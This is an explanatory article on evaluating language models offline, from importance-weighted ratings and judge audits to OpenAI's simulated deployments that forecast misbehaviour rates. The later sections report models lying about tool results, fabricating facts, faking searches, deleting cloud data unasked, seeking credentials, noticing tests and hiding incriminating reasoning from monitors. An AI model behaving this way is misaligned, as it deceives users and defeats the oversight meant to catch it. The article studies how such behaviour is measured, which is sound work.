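A new language model is much easier to run than a new robot policy, because a developer can have it answer last month's questions overnight. Judging the answers is harder, since someone has to read them. Many developers already have a log of old answers with ratings, so they may want to reweight those ratings to estimate how good the new model's answers are, instead of collecting new ratings.

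In this setting the situation x is the prompt and the action a is the whole answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens:

c(a | x) = Πₜ c(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

To compute the importance weight of a recorded answer, the analyst feeds the answer to each model, reads off the probability the model gives to each recorded token, and adds up the logarithms. Engineers call this teacher forcing. The weight is then

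w = exp( log c(a | x) − log d(a | x) )

A rating applies to the whole answer, so the estimate must use the whole-answer weight. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that weighting each token by its own ratio estimates a different quantity.

As with other long sequences, small differences multiply. If the candidate typically gives each recorded token a probability 3% lower than the deployed model does, a 300-token answer is about 9,300 times less likely under the candidate. The health-coaching study mentioned earlier, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, avoided this by treating only the coach's choice of tool and style as the action. It capped weights at 50, and the cap affected at most 0.29% of them.

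### A clone that should have had perfect weights

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested whole-answer weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The deployed policy was Llama 3.3 70B with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The four candidates were a clone of that policy, the same model with a different instruction, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version of the deployed model instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap judge model, scored every answer. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the scores treated as the truth.

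The clone used the same model, instruction and sampling temperature as the deployed policy and differed only in its random seed. A seed affects which answer the model draws but not the probability of drawing it. Every weight should therefore have been 1, and the effective sample size should have been 100%. It was measured at 26.2%, so the 4,961 answers were as informative as about 1,300 equally weighted ones.

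Importance weighting normally passes an on-policy check automatically, but it could fail here because the researchers computed the two probabilities separately, through a commercial hosting service. The gap shows that the service returned different probabilities for the same model and text, even after the researchers dropped 39 of the 5,000 prompts for missing or inconsistent probabilities.

Landesberg and Narayan suspect mismatched tokens, differences between sampling and scoring, and numerical noise in the service. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. The order may depend on how many requests the machine is handling at once. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports such differences between two programs running the same copy of Qwen3-8B. At one point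 in a sentence beginning "The problem states", the most likely next token was "that" in one program and a colon and a line break in the other.

Tiny differences per token can greatly reduce the effective sample size over a long answer. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) used a standard measure of the distance between two distributions and found a mismatch of 0.0008 nats per token for an ordinary text-generation engine. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the effective sample size after L tokens is about exp(−0.0016 · L) times the number of records. That is 45% of the records for 500 tokens and 26% for 840. The hosting service may have had larger or smaller errors, but ordinary numerical noise could plausibly explain much of the clone's result.

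The average-weight test from the click logs can sometimes detect this fault too. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports that average whole-answer weights moved away from 1 during training, a sign that the sampling and scoring programs disagreed. Landesberg and Narayan rescaled their weights to average 1, so the test cannot be used on them.

The clone also can't reveal an error that affects both calculations equally. The models generated their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. If a scoring service didn't apply that setting, the clone's weights would still be 1, but the larger model's weights would be wrong.

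### Healthy weights and random rankings

For the other three candidates, the raw effective sample size was below 1%, or fewer than 50 answers. Landesberg and Narayan therefore smoothed the weights:

1. Sort the answers by judge score.
2. Fit one set of weights that never falls as the score rises and another that never rises, by averaging neighbouring weights that are out of order.
3. Mix the two, optionally with a constant weight of 1, choosing the mixture that gives the estimate the lowest variance.
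4. If the weights still vary too much, pull them towards 1.

Suppose three answers, in order of judge score, have weights of 0, 3 and 0. The rising fit is 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the falling fit is 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Averaging the two fits gives weights of 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75. This raises the effective sample size from 1 to 2.7, even though the log still contains only one answer that the candidate would be likely to write.

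| Candidate | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, smoothed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different instruction | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The smoothed figures look excellent because step 4, by default, caps the variance of the weights at 1. This guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50% of the actual sample size, whatever the data.

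Landesberg and Narayan then measured how often each method ranked a pair of policies correctly, averaged over many sample sizes and amounts of labelled data. Importance weighting with smoothed weights was right 47% of the time, about chance. The best method, which was right 94% of the time, had each candidate write fresh answers to the same prompts and scored them with the judge, after correcting the judge's scores with some of GPT-5's. A doubly robust estimator that combined the fresh answers with the log was also right 94% of the time, so adding the log did not improve accuracy. OpenAI also regenerates answers, on real conversations, in the simulated deployments described below.

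Smoothing reduced the typical error in a policy's value from 0.160 to 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is as low as the error for fresh answers, which seems inconsistent with the random rankings. The likely explanation is that smoothed weights are close to 1. If every weight were exactly 1, every candidate would get the deployed policy's average score. The error figure leaves out the unhelpful policy, and the other candidates were probably about as good as the deployed one, so predicting the same value for all of them would be nearly right each time. As with the trivial insurance model, though, such predictions are useless for choosing between candidates.

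### Does coverage explain the failure?

Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage as well as bad probabilities. They measure how unlikely an answer is under the candidate, as the average of −log c per token, and set a threshold that 90% of the candidate's own answers fall below. Coverage is the share of logged answers that fall below that threshold. They recommend not relying on the log when coverage is under 70%, and only the clone reached that level.

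They also prove a lower limit on the standard error of an importance-weighted estimate. Let α be the share of the candidate's answers in the typical region (90% here), β the coverage, n the number of records and σ the smallest standard deviation of the outcome in that region. Let χ² measure how differently the two policies spread their answers within the region. Then

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²)

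The last two factors together multiply the error by 24 for the larger model and by 61 for the different instruction. Nearly all of this inflation comes from χ², which the analyst has to estimate from the same unreliable weights. The coverage term, α/√β, is only 0.9/√0.19, or 2.1, for the larger model and 1.3 for the different instruction. Even the clone has a reported inflation of 1.9, although a perfect copy should have none, and its coverage is 10 points below the 90% that a perfect copy would get.

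A simulation with exact probabilities gives better evidence of a coverage problem. When the policies differed moderately or greatly, coverage fell from over 80% for 25-token answers to under 1% for 400-token answers. The error of importance weighting grew by a factor of 20 to 50, while the error from fresh answers stayed the same. Exact probabilities would therefore not have made importance weighting reliable for long answers from a noticeably different model.

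Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge they can't cleanly separate the two causes in their real data. They argue that if bad probabilities were the only problem, smoothing should have improved the rankings more. This argument is weak because averaging wrong weights doesn't recover the right ones.

### Auditing the judge

Fresh answers remove the need for weights, but the estimate then depends on the judge. Landesberg and Narayan used labelled answers from the deployed policy to fit a curve f that predicts an answer's GPT-5 score from the judge's score and, in the best version, the answer's length. As with the regressions described earlier, the curve's average prediction on those answers equals their average label by construction.

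Their audit instead takes labelled answers from the candidate and tests whether the average error is zero:

E_c[y − f] = 0

The curve passed for the clone, the different instruction and the larger model. For the unhelpful policy, the average label was 0.31 below the prediction on a scale of 0 to 1, so the judge overrated those answers. The policy still ranked last, but its estimated value was far too high.

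The audit works because it uses labels for the candidate's own answers, which the log of the deployed policy can't supply. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per candidate. Adding the average error back to the estimate would correct it, as a few real runs correct a robot simulator, but they prefer to withhold the estimate because the correction fixes only the average. An estimate with a small bias can also pass the audit. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.02, so the audit would usually miss a bias of 0.03, which may be larger than the difference between two good models.

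Another limitation is that GPT-5 and the judge received identical scoring instructions and may share some biases. If both overrate confident answers, the audit will pass despite the error. In a separate experiment on programming problems, the researchers used software test results as the truth and found that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points.

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that correcting a judge's scores for one model with error rates measured on another can reverse which model appears better. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both model A and model B, but 30% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's. If A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, the judge accepts 66% of A's answers and 75% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% for A and (0.75 − 0.30)/0.60 = 75% for B, so the worse model appears to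 be 15 points better. Fiedler found such a reversal on real exam questions. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, one judge's ability to tell right from wrong biology answers was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a change in the judge's accuracy between one kind of task and another could serve as a warning sign that takes less work to check. Across 1,176 transfers of a calibration between domains, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the resulting error was only 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero. It fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

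### Matching answers by meaning

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, September 2026) proposes a way to reuse old human labels without computing answer probabilities. It needs new answers from the candidate, but they don't have to be labeled. A separate model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The method then weights the old answers so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. It does this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least total distance.

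In the simplest version, each new answer gives its share of the weight to the nearest old answer. If 30 of 1,000 new answers are closest to a particular old one, that answer gets a weight of 3%. (The software spreads the weight more smoothly.) With m for the judge's score, y for the human label and N new answers, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ m(new answerⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − mᵢ)

This estimator has the same form as the doubly robust estimator but uses distances instead of probabilities. An on-policy check that treats the old answers as the new ones would pass automatically, because each answer would be its own nearest neighbour. The weights would then be equal, the judge's scores would cancel, and the estimate would be the average label.

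For a different candidate, the method assumes that every kind of answer the candidate gives has old answers with similar embeddings, and that the judge's error depends only on the embedding and changes smoothly with it. The second assumption could easily fail, because two solutions to a sum may differ in a single digit and have nearly identical embeddings, although one is wrong. If the judge misses such mistakes and the candidate makes more of them than the old model did, the correction will be too small.

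Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. They used 1,600 labelled comparisons involving Koala-13B, an older model, to predict how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of four other models. People actually preferred GPT-4's answers 75.5% of the time. Using a majority vote of five small judge models, the method was off by an average of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for a correction that gave every old answer equal weight and 13.0 for a doubly robust estimator with estimated weights. On RewardBench 2, another preference dataset, the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 8.8 points and varied a lot between repetitions.

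A check of the overlap assumption, which needs no labels, gave results consistent with the difference between the datasets. For each new answer, the researchers compared the distance to the nearest old answer with the distance to the nearest other new answer. On Chatbot Arena the two distances were about equal. On RewardBench 2 the nearest old answer was nearly six times as far away as the nearest other new answer. The check can't test whether the judge's errors change smoothly, because that depends on the missing labels.

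The mathematical guarantee gives little assurance that the estimates are precise. Part of its error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of labelled answers and k is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Xiang and colleagues estimate that k is about 24 for Chatbot Arena, so halving that part would take 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many labels. The small errors in the experiment are better evidence for the method, but they come from a handful of candidates whose true win rates the researchers already knew.

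## OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI uses fresh answers to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Its existing test with difficult prompts is a poor guide to that, because the prompts are ones that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from ordinary ChatGPT conversations instead. Their method has six steps:

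1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Discard the rest of the conversation and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader (another language model) and have it label every reply for each kind of misbehaviour.
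5. Use the share of replies with each label as the forecast.
6. After the release, have the same grader label real replies from the new model, and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one reply in each simulated conversation. The earlier messages come from the old deployment, where users were responding to the old model. If a new model were so sympathetic that people confided in it more, the simulation wouldn't contain those conversations. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

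### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The main test was on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast its rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The team made the forecasts using conversations with GPT-5.2, then checked the forecasts against about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March.

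The team registered forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 was released, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. People had been using the model for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the held-out production results until 21 April, so the team still made the new forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common when the change was large. Across three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). Predictions based on OpenAI's difficult prompts were correct in 7 (54%). Three of their six misses were ties, because no model produced any extremist content in that test. For smaller changes, the two methods did about equally well, with 8 and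 9 correct out of 14. Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the difficult prompts got two.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
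| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast rate.

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, though the difference was well within chance. The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviours, so a few categories determined the average. The simulation predicted lying about tools much better than the baseline did and fabricated facts much worse, and these two differences almost exactly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted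 for most of the remaining deficit.

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast of no change correlates strongly with the observed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

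The simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. The same was true in 3 of the other 9. Singling out the categories with large changes favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change was bound to be wrong there, and a developer can't identify those categories before release. The 8 closer forecasts still show that the simulation detected some real changes.

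Because the forecasts were frozen, Williams and colleagues also found two mistakes in their analysis. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The simulation's average score was better than the no-change forecast's before they corrected this figure, though not significantly, and worse afterward. They also corrected an error in the rates estimated from the difficult prompts. The simulation was still more accurate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but they no longer treat this result as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

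### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because the new model's users bring it different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two with one extra run. Write r(A→B) for the rate of a misbehaviour when model A writes the replies in conversations held with model B, and r(A) for A's rate in production. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4→5.2), and its ratio to the observed rate splits into two factors:

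r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ]

The first bracket is an on-policy check in which GPT-5.4 answers its own users' messages again. The model and the conversations are the same as in production, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulation. In the second bracket, the model and the simulation stay the same and only the source of the conversations changes.

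Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 real replies. A fault in the simulation doubles the rate, so rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own conversations gives 40. GPT-5.2's users raised the risky topic half as often, so the forecast from their conversations is 20, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. If the fault remains at the next release but users' habits don't change, the forecast will be twice the true rate. Comparing only the first forecast with the outcome would not have revealed the fault.

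Williams and colleagues found that the two errors sometimes had opposite signs and partly cancelled out. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

For calculator hacking, this means the simulation was responsible for an error of at least a factor of 21/2.5, or about 8. Chance can't explain the miss, because in about 200,000 simulated replies the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three or four cases, while the observed rate would have produced about 70. The researchers suspect that such errors came mainly from software that sampled the model's replies differently from the production system, and they say they have since fixed this.

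The factor for conversations covers users adapting to a new model, as well as news, school terms and product changes that affect what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. They think sampling only the most recent conversations might therefore reduce this error. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation.

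The estimate of 2.5 also comes from runs inside the faulty simulation. If the simulation suppresses nearly all calculator hacking, the few remaining cases may not show how much the source of the conversations matters.

### Does the old model's error carry over?

OpenAI can't run the on-policy check on GPT-5.4 until people have used the model, and by then it has already decided to release it. Before release, it can only run GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's own conversations and compare the result with GPT-5.2's production rate. That check is useful for the GPT-5.4 forecast only if the simulation distorts both models' behaviour in about the same way.

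The published figures allow a rough test for nine kinds of disallowed content. They include simulated rates for GPT-5.2, apparently from its own conversations. A value of 1 in this table means that the simulated rate equals the observed one:

| Category | GPT-5.2: simulated ÷ observed | GPT-5.4: forecast ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Violence | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.64 |
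| Self-harm | 1.24 | 1.49 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Sexual content | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Extremism | 1.00 | 0.28 |

For harassment and violence, the check on GPT-5.2 would have predicted the error on GPT-5.4 well. For sexual content involving minors, the check found almost no error, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was about a third too low. Dividing each forecast by GPT-5.2's ratio would have improved four of them, made two clearly worse and hardly changed the other three. The evidence is weak, because the rarest categories had only a few simulated cases and the second column also includes the effect of different conversations.

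OpenAI now makes a similar correction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts changes by comparing two simulations, one with the new model and one with the old, on the same old conversations:

predicted change = r(new→old) / r(old→old)

Any fault that multiplies both rates by the same amount cancels. A fault that affects the new model more does not.

Suppose a fault in the simulation hides every misbehaviour that involves the browser. The old model misbehaves 20 times per 100,000 replies, and 2 of those involve the browser, so its simulated rate is 18 and it nearly passes the check. The new model misbehaves 50 times per 100,000 replies, and 40 of those involve the browser, so its simulated rate is 10. Comparing the simulated rates predicts a fall of 44%, but the true rate rises by 150%. The check misses the fault because the new model does more of what the simulation gets wrong,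 as in the formula for the direct method's error.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI ran the check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as concealing uncertainty. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not. The comparison of simulations predicted a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have completed a task. OpenAI didn't correct for testing many categories at once, so some of the changes it reports could be due to chance.

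OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it changed the simulation so much afterwards that it couldn't score them fairly. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old measurement procedure running alongside the new one until the forecasts are scored.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

A model may need only the conversation to write a chat reply, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network. The results depend on the state of the files, programs and network services at the time, which may be impossible to recreate. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent.

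Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had worked with its coding agent, Codex, all with the full state of the code available. When the new model calls a tool, the simulator produces a plausible response, with four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical call can get the identical result, including any temporary failure;
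- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, OpenAI showed a judge model the real continuation of a session and the simulated one, in random order, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfectly realistic, the judge would pick it half the time. The judge picked it 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help. But the judge was a version of GPT-5.4 with special instructions, and a better judge might detect more differences. In later tests, a different judge picked the simulated session 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra.

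Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the simulated misbehaviour rates are right, because a session can look realistic but lack the rare circumstances that lead a model to misbehave. A direct check is to run the old model in the simulation and compare its simulated misbehaviour rates with its real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's rates in this check were "just about" within the margins of error.

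The simulation also predicted that a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than a check on the old model, but the prediction wasn't based only on the old model's data, because some of the sessions in the simulation came from a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

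### When the model notices, or its reasoning is unclear

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. This is clearly less of a problem with conversations from real users than with artificial tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records of its work as real use or tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests and 5.4% of those from production. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated replies to GPT-5.2's own users.

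That result is another on-policy check, since GPT-5.2 was answering its own users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so we can't tell how much of Astra's increase over them comes from the simulation and how much from Astra being more likely to mention testing in any setting.

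In this simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags for seriously misaligned actions and Astra received 34, or 53% fewer. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. When OpenAI left out sessions in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags, so openly stated suspicion doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

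The grader may also miss some misbehaviour, because for many kinds it looks for evidence of intent in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to. The fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore partly reflect misbehaviour that became harder to detect. But Astra also behaved better in several tests of its actions, such as whether it attacked a forbidden target, which suggests that at least some of the improvement is real.

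Comparing forecasts with production doesn't expose mistakes that the grader makes at the same rate in both. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 300 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches half of them. A perfect simulation would forecast 150, and the grader would find 150 in production. The forecast would look right, but the true rate would be twice as high. Only a separate check of the labels, such as the audit of a judge described earlier, could reveal the grader's misses.

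### A test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

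The rates estimated from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used the WildChat rates to predict which of two models would do better in production, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Older conversations therefore give considerably less accurate forecasts but are still somewhat useful for predicting how newer models will behave.

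Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. They found that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often when responding to old public conversations as it had in production, even though this behaviour first appeared long after people wrote those conversations. For six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, the errors in the estimates were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

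Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, as expected when the grader has to infer whether the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those 11 were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may be measuring general quality, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They had production data only for OpenAI's models, so they couldn't check the predicted rates for the others.

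### Rare failures and new uses

A simulation can find only failures that occur in its sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing a case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which would mean using importance weights again.

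The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has similar limits. For GPT-5.4, the team searched the production conversations and concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of them. This assumes that the search finds every new kind with at least ten cases in the sample. The researchers established afterwards that the search would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before its release. That is the only direct evidence for the assumption, but calculator hacking was relatively common.

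A new ability can also change what people ask for. If a new model were the first that could manage someone's bank account, old conversations would contain few requests to move money, and regenerating the last reply wouldn't add any. Users might also come to trust the model with larger sums over several weeks.

Williams and colleagues studied conversations from successive versions of ChatGPT over about eight months, excluding file attachments, business accounts and the coding agent. They warn that their results are not evidence of accuracy after a sudden change in what a model can do.
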